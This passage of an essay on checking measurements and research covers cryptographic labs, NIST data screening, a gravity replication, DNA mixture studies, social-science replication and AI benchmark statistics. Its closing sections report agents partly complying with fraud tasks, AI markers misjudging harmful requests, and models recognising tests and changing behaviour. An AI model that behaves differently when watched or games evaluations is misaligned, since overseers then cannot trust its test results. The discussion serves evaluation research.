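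By this standard, the cryptographic programme relies too much on reviewing documents. The vendor chooses the laboratory, and the government does not repeat its tests. The government could review routine reports more lightly and pay a second laboratory to repeat parts of the testing for a random fifth of modules. If a laboratory falsified reports on ten modules, the chance that none would be retested would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Repeating every test would be too expensive because testing one module takes months, but the first laboratory would not know in advance which parts the second would repeat.

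Nobody has shown that cryptographic laboratories falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, and the laboratories probably have more to lose. There are only 23, and Duflo and colleagues think auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives to protect their reputations. But they add that recent American experience shows even very concentrated markets need oversight. Random retests would be useful even if every laboratory were honest, because they would find mistakes and give buyers a measured error rate.

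Random assignment would be harder to introduce because laboratories specialise, and a new one has to learn a complicated product before it can test the product well. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business. If vendors must keep their choice of laboratory, the programme could at least publish retest results for each laboratory by name, as BIPM does for the national institutes. A vendor that chose a lenient laboratory would then have to explain the choice to its customers.

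## Applying the model to published research

Journal referees, like NIST's cryptography reviewers, read a report without repeating the work, and they rarely have time to check long tables of numbers. NIST checks the numbers for referees in one branch of chemistry.

### Screening data for journals

Engineers who design a distillation plant need the densities, viscosities and boiling behaviour of the liquids in it, and a wrong figure can lead them to buy the wrong equipment. NIST's Thermodynamics Research Center collects such data from published papers. *Improvement of Quality in Publication of Experimental Thermophysical Property Data* (Chirico, Frenkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how the center also came to check new papers for five journals, which together published about 80% of the field's data.

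NIST needed several attempts to find the right time for the check. From 2003 it examined papers that journals had already accepted, so the errors reached print and most corrections followed many months later. In 2009 it moved the check to before peer review, but its staff then spent much of their time improving papers that journals later rejected for other reasons. Since 2011 NIST has checked papers after peer review but before acceptance. Authors are eager to correct their data at that stage because it is the only remaining obstacle to publication.

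Chemistry students enter the paper's data into a program that plots them, and NIST staff look for anomalies. A second program tests whether the data obey the laws of thermodynamics and compares them with earlier measurements in NIST's database, which held 4.9 million measurements in 2013. NIST then reports any problems to the editor, who decides what to do.

About a third of the papers needed correcting, though few had problems that could not be fixed. NIST's announcement, *Beyond Peer Review*, describes these papers as "submitted" to the journals, which understates the finding because referees had already approved them. *Current State of Thermophysical Property Measurements and Reporting in Scientific Publications* (Bazyleva, Diky and colleagues, 2019) puts the share with fixable problems at up to half and reports that journals outside the scheme generally did worse.

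Some of the errors were clerical. One paper had swapped the columns for liquid and vapour, which made the data set useless until the authors switched them back. Other errors were more serious. One group claimed an uncertainty of 1% for viscosities that were 12% and 20% higher than several other laboratories had found. To show good agreement with the literature, it cited a single earlier value, which was its own. The journal rejected the paper.

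The most common fault was an uncertainty that was missing or far too small. One paper gave its pressures an uncertainty of 0.01 kilopascals, although the readings scattered by about 2 kilopascals. Authors often copy the uncertainty from the instrument's brochure and overlook impurities in the sample. If a liquid is 99% pure and the unknown impurity differs from it in density by 10%, the impurity shifts the density by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%. That is 200 times the uncertainty one manufacturer advertises.

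This kind of screening is biased towards accepted values, since a correct result that contradicts the literature looks just like a mistake. The journals will publish such a result if the authors justify their uncertainties and discuss the conflict. Invented data that agree with earlier measurements would probably pass the screening. The error figures come from the people who run the scheme, although the examples they print are easy to verify.

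NIST now publishes cases where it cannot tell which of two conflicting measurements is wrong. *Challenges and Research Opportunities in Chemical Thermodynamics, Thermophysics, and Materials Property Science* (Diky, Altamash and colleagues, 2026) describes an online list of 619 unresolved conflicts and anomalies, 256 of them about how well solids dissolve. A disagreement is generally listed only if it exceeds three times the joint uncertainty. Each case has a public page where researchers can discuss it and add new measurements.

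### Repeating a measurement of gravity

The most famous unresolved conflict of this kind concerns the gravitational constant, which determines how strongly two masses attract each other. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, found that the 16 measurements behind the officially recommended value scatter about 3.5 times as much as their stated uncertainties imply.

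Physicists usually respond to this disagreement by building a new apparatus, which adds another value. Stephan Schlamminger of NIST instead spent ten years repeating a BIPM experiment with BIPM's own equipment. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of the constant.

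In the experiment, four heavy cylinders stand on a carousel around four smaller ones, which sit on a disc hanging from a thin metal ribbon. The heavy cylinders attract the small ones and twist the ribbon, and the angle of the twist gives the strength of gravity. The team also measured the force by applying just enough voltage to nearby electrodes to stop the disc from turning. They made both measurements with copper masses and then with sapphire ones, in case the material mattered.

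Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer his result towards BIPM's. According to NIST, he asked a colleague, Patrick Abbott, to subtract a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and seal the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022, but he realised in time that he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He read out the number at a conference on 11 July 2024.

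After two more years of analysis, the team published a value of 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², which is 0.0235% below BIPM's. A summary on NIST's website gives 6.67366 and a gap of 0.0281%, but it leaves out one of the published paper's authors and is probably an earlier draft. Either gap is at least seven times NIST's uncertainty of about 0.003%. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* points out that the new value is closer than BIPM's to the recommended one.

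The envelope kept the analysis blind only until July 2024, so any adjustments in the last two years were not blind. Using the same equipment also limited what the experiment could show, because even if the results had agreed, both might have contained the same error from the apparatus. The results disagreed, so at least one team must have missed something, and the shared equipment leaves fewer places to look for it than two unrelated machines would.

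NIST's copper and sapphire results differ more than its description of them as "virtually identical" implies. When the voltage held the disc still, the sapphire value was 0.015% below the copper one, more than three times their combined uncertainty if the errors were independent. Kumar's analysis of the NIST data found that the two ways of measuring the force differed by about the same twisting force, 1.9 trillionths of a newton-metre, with either material. A faulty calibration would have caused a smaller difference for sapphire, because the total force was less than half as large. This suggests that a constant disturbance caused the difference, though only one of the four comparisons used sapphire.

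### Reviewing forensic methods

NIST also studies whether whole methods are reliable, particularly in forensic science. Police laboratories often interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. In 2013 NIST sent 108 American and Canadian laboratories the same computer files of DNA data from five invented cases, so any differences in their conclusions had to come from interpretation. NIST knew the right answers because it had chosen the DNA. According to NIST's *MIX13 Interlaboratory Study on DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2018), the laboratories' conclusions about the most complex mixtures varied significantly.

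The worst results came from a mock bank robbery with three suspects. The biologist Greg Hampikian reported in the *New York Times* in 2018 that 74 of the 108 laboratories had wrongly linked the third suspect, who was innocent, to the evidence.

NIST had designed this mixture to be misleading. At each place in the genome that laboratories examine, a person has at most two variants, so four people can have up to eight between them. NIST chose four people who together had no more than four variants at any of these places, so the sample looked like DNA from two people. Many laboratories then used a method called combined probability of inclusion, which counts a suspect as a possible contributor if all of their variants appear in the mixture.

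Suppose a DNA mixture shows four variants at one place, and each makes up 20% of the variants in the population. Each of a person's two variants then has an 80% chance of being among the four, so 0.8² = 64% of people would fit. The share who fit at all of 15 such places is 0.64¹⁵, or about 1 in 800. In a city of a million, about 1,200 people would fit, so a fit is weaker evidence against a suspect than it may sound.

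John Butler, who led the study, said the mixture was meant to show that the method can include innocent people, according to Criminal Legal News. The 74 wrong answers are therefore not an error rate for ordinary cases, and NIST adds that some laboratories skipped their usual review by a second analyst. But the wrong answers do show that laboratories across the country were using a method that could fail badly without their noticing.

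NIST handled the release of the results less well. It presented them at meetings and put a summary online in 2014, but the full paper did not appear until 2018. It also kept each laboratory's answers anonymous, whereas BIPM names the national institutes in its comparisons. Anonymity probably encouraged laboratories to take part, but it meant that a defendant could not find out whether the laboratory in their own case had implicated the innocent man.

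NIST then reviewed all the evidence on DNA mixtures. Its 2021 draft concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to judge the methods' reliability, according to HSToday. Some forensic scientists objected. Forensic Magazine's *NIST Publishes Report on DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods* reports that NIST received 63 sets of comments, totaling almost 450 pages. Bille, Coble and colleagues (2022) responded with their own study of proficiency tests, *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation*. The final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, by Butler, Iyer and colleagues, came out in December 2024. The process was slow, but critics could read the draft, see its sources and respond before NIST finalized the text.

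### Explaining a disagreement instead of scoring it

In May 2018, 63 people from measurement institutes, universities, companies, funders and journals met at NPL in Britain to discuss what the institutes could do about unreliable research. *Improving Reproducibility in Research* (Hanisch, Gilmore and Plant, 2019) reports their conclusions. Anne Plant of NIST argued that researchers should focus less on reproducibility and more on confidence in measurement. A repeated result can be wrong both times, and a failed repetition may only mean that an unnoticed condition changed.

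This argument implies that explaining where the uncertainty comes from is more useful than giving a verdict of "replicated" or "failed". The gravity experiment supports this. "Failed" would describe its outcome fairly, but the next team would learn nothing from that verdict about air pressure or a constant twisting force.

Hanisch and colleagues therefore want the institutes to organise more comparisons, supply more reference materials and data, and train researchers to estimate uncertainty. At the workshop, Jim Smith of the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, cited an estimate that about $28 billion of American spending on preclinical research goes to work that others cannot reproduce. In that estimate, biological reagents and reference materials account for 36% of the problem, study design for 28%, data analysis and reporting for 26%, and laboratory protocols for 11%. Measurement institutes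 have expertise in reagents and reference materials, but they can do less about problems such as a researcher trying twenty analyses and publishing only the one that worked.

Most of the participants came from measurement institutes, which may explain why they saw a large role for such institutes. Their argument is also more useful for explaining a disagreement than for discovering one. Researchers who have fooled themselves will often sincerely report a small uncertainty, and someone has to repeat the study to find the error.

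### SCORE and the National Institutes of Health

The largest attempt so far to do this for the social sciences is SCORE, which the American defence research agency DARPA started in 2019. DARPA wanted software that could estimate how much confidence a published claim deserves. To test such estimates, it needed to know which claims were sound, so it paid for many checks. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit, coordinated hundreds of researchers, who drew claims from papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018.

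Tyner and colleagues reported the replications in *Nature* in 2026. The teams collected new data to test 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Other SCORE teams worked with the original data. One sought the data for 600 papers and could get them for only about a quarter. It got exactly the published result for about half of the papers where it could attempt the calculation. Another team gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts, who chose their own methods. About three-quarters of the new analyses reached the same conclusion as the original, but only about a third found nearly the same effect size.

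These results are the best evidence that ordinary peer review leaves many weak findings in the social sciences. They do not give an exact failure rate, because the teams could repeat only the studies that were practical to repeat.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public biomedical research in the country, wants to go further. NIH has announced an agency-wide initiative to make replication a scientific discipline in its own right, with permanent infrastructure and rewards for researchers who do it. A detailed plan followed in 2026. NIH's *R3PEATS* proposes to spend $161.71 million over five years, starting in fiscal year 2027:

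| Part of the plan | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Four centres that repeat important studies | 74.40 |
| Three partnerships to test new incentives, such as different promotion criteria | 40.25 |
| A centre for training and public outreach | 24.37 |
| A centre for coordination, review and small grants | 18.94 |
| NIH staff and workshops | 3.75 |

Before each experiment, the replication centres would agree on what counts as success, and afterwards they would investigate why the result did or did not hold up. They would also act as an independent "reading center", which measures the strength of the evidence for findings of wide interest. These roles are quite close to what the NPL workshop asked for.

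In January 2026, NIH's advisers liked an earlier version of the plan but worried that it would cover only a small group of studies. The revised version adds small grants for other laboratories to repeat studies and build on them.

### A court for scientific facts

The idea of a permanent body to settle scientific disputes is much older. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for scientific judgment, soon known as the "science court", to advise governments on questions such as the safety of a technology. A presidential task force designed a trial version in 1976. Each side would submit statements of fact for the other to accept or challenge. Advocates would then argue over the disputed statements before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, who would publish findings on the facts and leave policy to politicians.

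Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from policy neatly, and thought a science court would reward skilful debaters. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota proposed one for a bitter dispute over a power line, but the two sides could not agree on what it should decide, and it never met.

The exchange of statements was the best part of the plan because it would have shown both sides how much they already agreed on. The weakest part was that the judges would hear arguments without commissioning measurements, which is how William Schuyler reached the wrong conclusion about Newman's energy machine.

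### The case for a standing institute

A modern version would be an institute that repeats studies instead of hearing arguments about them. Its supporters have to show that published findings are definite enough to test, and many in the social sciences are not. The SCORE analysts had identical data and a stated claim, yet most got a noticeably different effect size because the papers left so many choices open.

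Laboratory biology has a similar problem with conditions that nobody thinks to record. Smith described a study in which mice and rats showed less pain when the experimenter was a man. Before that discovery, two careful teams could have tested the same painkiller by the same written method and got different results.

A finding that is too vague to test usually depends on several claims that can be tested. An institute may be unable to say whether a drug "relieves pain in rodents", but it can check whether the bottle contains the drug, whether the cells are of the stated type and whether the published code produces the published figures. These checks are cheaper than repeating the study, and their results are much harder to dispute.

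An institute that cannot check everything also has considerable power in choosing what to check. A body that only repeated studies of one industry's products could damage that industry without publishing a false result. The Thermodynamics Research Center avoids the problem by checking every paper within its scope. SCORE reduced it by sampling from a defined set of journals. R3PEATS would take suggestions from outside scientists and choose among them based on feasibility and likely impact. This would direct the money to studies that matter, but the results would be weak evidence about research in general.

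The selection process in R3PEATS is also flawed. The organisations that win the grants would nominate the members of the committee that reviews their projects, though NIH would have to approve the members and share in the selection. It would be better to let people with no grant from the programme choose the committee, and to pick some of the studies by lottery.

Cost limits any such institute to checking a tiny share of research. If the average replication cost $250,000, the $74.4 million for the four centres would pay for at most about 300 in five years. Biology experiments also tend to take longer than planned. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which the Center for Open Science helped run, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. After eight years it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. None of the original papers gave enough detail to repeat the work without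 asking their authors.

Still, the possible savings are large. R3PEATS would cost about $32 million a year. If the $28 billion estimate is an annual figure and roughly right, the programme would pay for itself by preventing just over 0.1% of the waste. The estimate is rough, and work that others cannot reproduce is not always worthless, but the margin is wide enough to justify trying the programme. The money would be best spent on checking findings that somebody is about to rely on, such as the basis for an expensive clinical trial.

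### What one failure proves

Even a well-run replication can fail when the original finding is true. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of appearing to confirm a false one. If earlier evidence gave the finding a 50% chance of being true, the chance after a failure is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.975) = 9%.

This would be a good reason to abandon the finding. But if the earlier evidence was strong enough to make it 90% likely, the chance after the same failure is

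(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.975) = 48%.

The finding is now about as likely to be true as false, so it makes sense to repeat the study again. A small replication with only a 50% chance of detecting the effect would leave the finding 82% likely to be true.

Whether a replication counts as a failure also depends on the criterion used. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications and found success rates from about 29% to 75%. An institute that published only "replicated" or "failed" would hide its choice of criterion. R3PEATS is right to fix the criteria in advance, but it should also publish the size of each effect with its uncertainty, so that readers can apply other criteria.

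### Official verdicts and dissent

A government that announces which findings have failed could also discourage scientists from defending them. Americans have argued about this since 23 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order requires federal agencies to use and fund science that is reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Most scientists would agree with this list, and reformers had campaigned for many of the items for years.

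The dispute is mainly about enforcement. Under the order, a senior official appointed by the agency's head handles alleged violations and can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, arguing that political appointees could use it to discredit research they disliked and punish the researchers. The Center for Open Science, which promotes many of the same practices, also objected to giving political appointees this role.

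Defenders of the order reply that public trust in science has fallen, that voluntary reform has been slow, and that taxpayers are entitled to reliable research. They can also point out that the order directs agencies to consider dissenting views and to protect employees who hold them.

The critics have the better argument about enforcement. Good standards can do harm if officials apply them selectively, and almost any study falls short of some item on the list. For example, nobody can ethically repeat a study of people exposed to a toxic spill, so an official who wanted to ignore the study could truthfully say that no one had replicated it. The promise to protect dissent is also weaker when the agency head chooses who judges violations.

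The danger comes from combining the power to judge a finding with the power to discipline its author, not from replication itself. NIST's review of DNA mixtures was official too, but forensic scientists attacked it in print without risking punishment from NIST. NIH is in a delicate position because R3PEATS takes its definitions partly from the White House guidance on the order, and the agency decides which scientists get grants. A scientist whose finding failed to replicate in one of its centres might hesitate to complain. NIH could reduce this fear by promising that a failed replication will not count against anyone's next grant application, and by publishing the original authors' reply next to each result.

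Mathematicians increasingly have a way to settle disputes without an official verdict. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) notes that mathematical claims depend on proof instead of physical experiment. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules. When Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 of the densest way to stack spheres, the journal's referees worked on it for years and said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, which computers finished checking in 2014. Anyone who doubts such a proof can run the checker again, or write another one, without having to trust Hales, the referees or an institute. People still have to read the theorem to make sure it means what they think it means, but it is usually far shorter than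 its proof. A program can't check a claim about mice or gravity this way, because somebody has to make the measurements first.

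## Whether the abilities of AI systems can be measured in the same way

It is often unclear what scores on tests of AI systems measure. Suppose a company says that its medical chatbot gives safe advice about feverish children, and cites a score of 70% on 200 test questions. A measurement institute could state which quantity a thermometer reading describes, which reference the reading is traceable to and how uncertain it is. Someone has to supply the same information about the chatbot's score before a parent or a hospital can rely on it.

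### What a score describes

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of marking the answers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as an observation that depends not only on the model but also on the version of the benchmark, the instructions to the model, the computing budget, the marking method and the date. On this view, a score differs from the mass of a metal weight, which is a property of the weight itself.

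With AI agents, even the object under test is unclear. An agent consists of a model and a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model use tools such as a web browser over many steps. According to a textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, the scaffold contributes substantially to an agent's performance, so the score measures the model and scaffold together.

A careful company could specify all of this. Its measurand would then be the share of these 200 questions that this version of the chatbot answers correctly under these conditions. That is definite, but parents want to know whether the chatbot will give them safe advice. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, could easily be poor here. A written test question usually gives the child's age and temperature, but a frightened parent may leave out the age, and a safe chatbot would have to ask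 for it.

Consistent scores do not show that a test is valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark that ranks models almost identically every time. Its questions come from a popular programming tutorial site, and the top models are the ones whose training data included that site. Running the test again would not expose the problem, just as repeated measurements would not expose a hospital laboratory's constant error in measuring vitamin D. The hospital can buy a blood sample with a certified value to check for such an error, but there is no equivalent reference for AI systems, such as a chatbot with a certified level of safety.

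### The margin of error

Evaluators have made more progress on uncertainty. If the 200 questions are a random sample of the questions that matter, the standard uncertainty of the chatbot's score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the score is 70% give or take 6 points.

This formula suits only one of two quantities that evaluators often confuse. In February 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that *benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

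The difference affects how an evaluator should spend money. A chatbot may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so evaluators often ask each question several times. Suppose that 0.15 of the total variance of 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30) comes from differences between questions and the other 0.06 from inconsistent answers to the same question. With *k* answers to each question, the standard uncertainties are

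- benchmark accuracy: √(0.06 / 200*k*)
- generalized accuracy: √((0.15 + 0.06/*k*) / 200)

The table shows the resulting 95% margins.

| Quantity | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ± 3.4 points | ± 1.1 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ± 6.4 points | ± 5.5 points |

Asking each question ten times gives a precise result for these 200 questions but adds little information about accuracy on similar ones. Asking 800 questions once each would reduce the margin for generalized accuracy to 3.2 points, with less than half as many answers. NIST warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully announce that its chatbot beat a rival's on a benchmark, even though the evidence does not show that it would do better on new questions.

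### What mixed models add

NIST also tried a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every question at the same time. In a simple version, the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Because many models answer the same questions, all their results help estimate how hard each question is.

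NIST applied the method to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions hold, the method gives nearly the same generalized accuracy as a plain average, with a smaller margin of error. It also shows differences that an average doesn't. For example, the models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, they tended to answer each question consistently, but some questions were much harder for them than others. On the logic problems, they more often gave different answers to the same question. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer might therefore help with logic problems, but would help less with table problems that a model consistently gets wrong.

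The weak point is the "wider population of similar questions". Pollsters can draw a sample from a list of voters, but nobody has a list of all possible graduate-level science questions, and benchmark writers do not choose their questions at random. The chatbot company could do better by sampling messages that parents have actually sent. Even then, the margin would cover only the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, not the effect of changing the instructions, the tools or the amount of computation.

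### Three institutes test one model

Government institutes have measured some of these effects by jointly testing the same models. Their group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The first of its three joint exercises most resembled an interlaboratory comparison.

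In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they recorded for the model on school mathematics problems and a reading test.

| Institute | Mathematics (% correct) | Reading (F1 score, %) | Instructions for the reading test |
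|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans even used the same examples. The first results still differed by more than 5 points. After sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the institutes found that the differences came from the limits on answer length and the way their software extracted the final answer, not from the model's ability at mathematics.

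The benchmark, GSM8K, has 1,319 test questions, so Singapore's first score had a standard uncertainty of about 0.8 points. The correction changed the score by 6.3 points, much more than that uncertainty would have led anyone to expect.

The institutes described the corrected results as aligned, but the British score remained 1.6 points below the American one. The "±" figures match the standard uncertainties that the formula gives for 1,319 questions. On that reading, the E score that calibration laboratories use is

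1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.02,

just over the limit of 1. The disagreement is probably more significant than this suggests. Both institutes asked the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have affected both scores equally. Some small difference in procedure probably remained.

The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately chose different instructions for the model. The American institute spent extra time improving its instructions and got a score 9.4 points higher than the British institute did. Neither score is wrong. The American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would get. Network members have since agreed that evaluators should decide in advance whether to measure the best possible performance or the performance to expect in ordinary use.

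National institutes can measure a kilogram with a Kibble balance or a silicon sphere and agree to within a few parts in a hundred million, because mass does not depend on the method of measuring it. A benchmark score changes with the method, so the definition of what is being measured has to include the procedure. The same is true of some useful physical measurements, such as the octane rating of petrol. A laboratory finds the rating by running the petrol in a standard engine and comparing it with mixtures of two reference liquids. A different engine or different conditions could give a different number, but drivers can still use the official one to choose a fuel that suits their car.

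In the first exercise, Singapore found its error because two other institutes had tested the same model. An evaluator could get a similar check by keeping a copy of an open model with agreed scores as a reference and running it before every evaluation, as a hospital laboratory runs a reference sample. A wrong score would reveal a fault in the test software, but a correct score would not rule one out, because a newer model might write longer answers and hit a length limit that the reference model never reached.

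### Disagreement about what is safe

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

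In the first part, Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes in other countries translated the tasks and marked the results, so this part mainly compared markers. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and others were innocent but risky, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password. On average, human markers judged that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%.

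Two more AI models marked the same attempts. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with the human markers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the AI markers classified the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask for details. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI markers did not.

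People also disagreed with each other, and could not always settle whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), a further study of data leaks, also listed differing opinions about a task and its context as a possible reason for inconsistent marking.

The laboratory technicians who disagreed about which cells were neutrophils had the same problem, and pictures of agreed examples could help here too. Adding tasks would not help, because the AI markers were more lenient than people in most languages, and an error that usually goes in one direction does not average out. A larger test would only shrink the sampling margin, which is about 8 points with 156 tasks.

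### Changing one setting at a time

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and European Union teams started from common settings and then changed one setting at a time. Two open models made ten attempts at each of 119 tasks from two benchmarks. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed.

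This is only weak evidence that settings seldom matter, because the teams tested two models and a few small changes. The 2024 reading test had already shown that better instructions can help a lot. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few tasks first and checking that success was possible on every task.

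On one of the two benchmarks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half the tasks. Evaluators must therefore also choose whether the measurand is the chance of success in one attempt or in several. If an agent has a 30% chance of breaking into a computer in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A bank that fears attackers should care about the 97%, but a firm that wants to hire out the same agent as a security tester may care more about the 30%, because its customers expect the agent to work the first time.

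In comments on NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests (NIST AI 800-2), researchers at Princeton argued that reliability should be a separate evaluation objective. They based this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The International Network completed its first guidance in July 2026, building on NIST's. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's guidance explains how to make results comparable, both when models generate answers and when evaluators score them.

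### A common scale or a test for each use

Some researchers want AI evaluation to have a theory of measurement like the one behind physical units. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that evaluators should first identify a property's type of scale, because that determines which statements about the property make sense. Energy use has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model uses twice as much as another. A leaderboard only ranks models. Even ability estimates from a mixed model have no natural zero, so calling one system "twice as capable" on that scale is meaningless.

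Sometimes there may be no scale at all. Suppose three chatbots take three tests, with these results:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A | B | C |
| Drug doses | B | C | A |
| Talking to parents | C | A | B |

Chatbot A beats chatbot B on two of three tests, B beats chatbot C on two, and C beats A on two. No single number for "medical ability" can represent these results. An average score would still rank the chatbots, but the ranking would depend on how much weight the evaluator gave each test.

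One remedy is to measure several abilities separately. Ai2, a research institute, has done this with results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions, using a statistical method that allows one question to depend on several abilities. Perrier's proposal is an outline with no new measurements, so it cannot show that a general theory would work. But Perrier's demand that evaluators justify their scales is reasonable, and evaluators could start meeting it now.

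NIST took a different approach in a draft published in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The consultant Marks (2026) explains in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that an organisation first states its objectives, then decides what to measure, carries out the tests and finally questions what the results mean. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass.

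Custom tests are better for construct validity. A children's hospital could test a chatbot on its own patients' questions, in the languages their parents speak. But if another hospital designed a different test, nobody could say which hospital had the safer chatbot. Perrier wants results that researchers can compare across systems and laboratories, and custom tests make such comparisons harder.

The two aims are compatible if the hospitals share part of the test. Both could run the same few hundred questions under the same settings and then add local ones. Fever thermometers already work this way, since they all use the same degree while the acceptable error is decided separately. NIST seems unwilling to prescribe the shared part yet. In an outline for a separate standard on testing AI, it wrote that methods were changing too fast for specific recommendations.

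Custom assessments also need a way to calculate their uncertainty. In a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST combined several indicators into a measure of a broader property, but in November 2025 it was still developing methods to calculate how uncertainty in the indicators affects the combined measure.

### Models and tests that keep changing

BIPM can measure the same kilogram weight again after five years. But an AI company may replace its model within months, and a model that can learn from its users may change during the test. An evaluator can prevent changes during the test by using a frozen copy, but the results then apply only to that copy. Evidence that a test predicts safe behaviour may also not apply to a new kind of model.

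The tests have to change as well. Once models get nearly every question right, as they do on the school mathematics problems, the benchmark can no longer show which model is better. Evaluators then write a harder version, and the new scores may not be on the same scale as the old ones.

Costa examined this for a measure from METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Across the seven models with results on both the old and new versions of the test, the new results rose 1.2 times as fast as the old ones on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A model with 16 times another's task length on the old version would therefore have about 28 times the other's task length on the new one. Anyone who joined the two series could mistake a change in the test for faster progress.

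BIPM avoids jumps in the kilogram by limiting each change to 5 µg, which it can do because the underlying definition stays fixed. AI evaluators could instead check for a change of scale between two versions of a test by running a group of old and new models on both. Costa estimates that they would need 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% change reliably. METR's programme produced 73% of the quantitative results in his sample, which shows how rarely anyone checks such results independently.

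Developers also train their models to do well on tests. Marks reports that NIST's draft framework warns of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Even if the questions are secret, as in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. Training on medical questions, for example, may make the model better at medicine or only better at medical examinations, and the score cannot show which.

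### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas weighing an object does not change its mass. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often recognise when they are in a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

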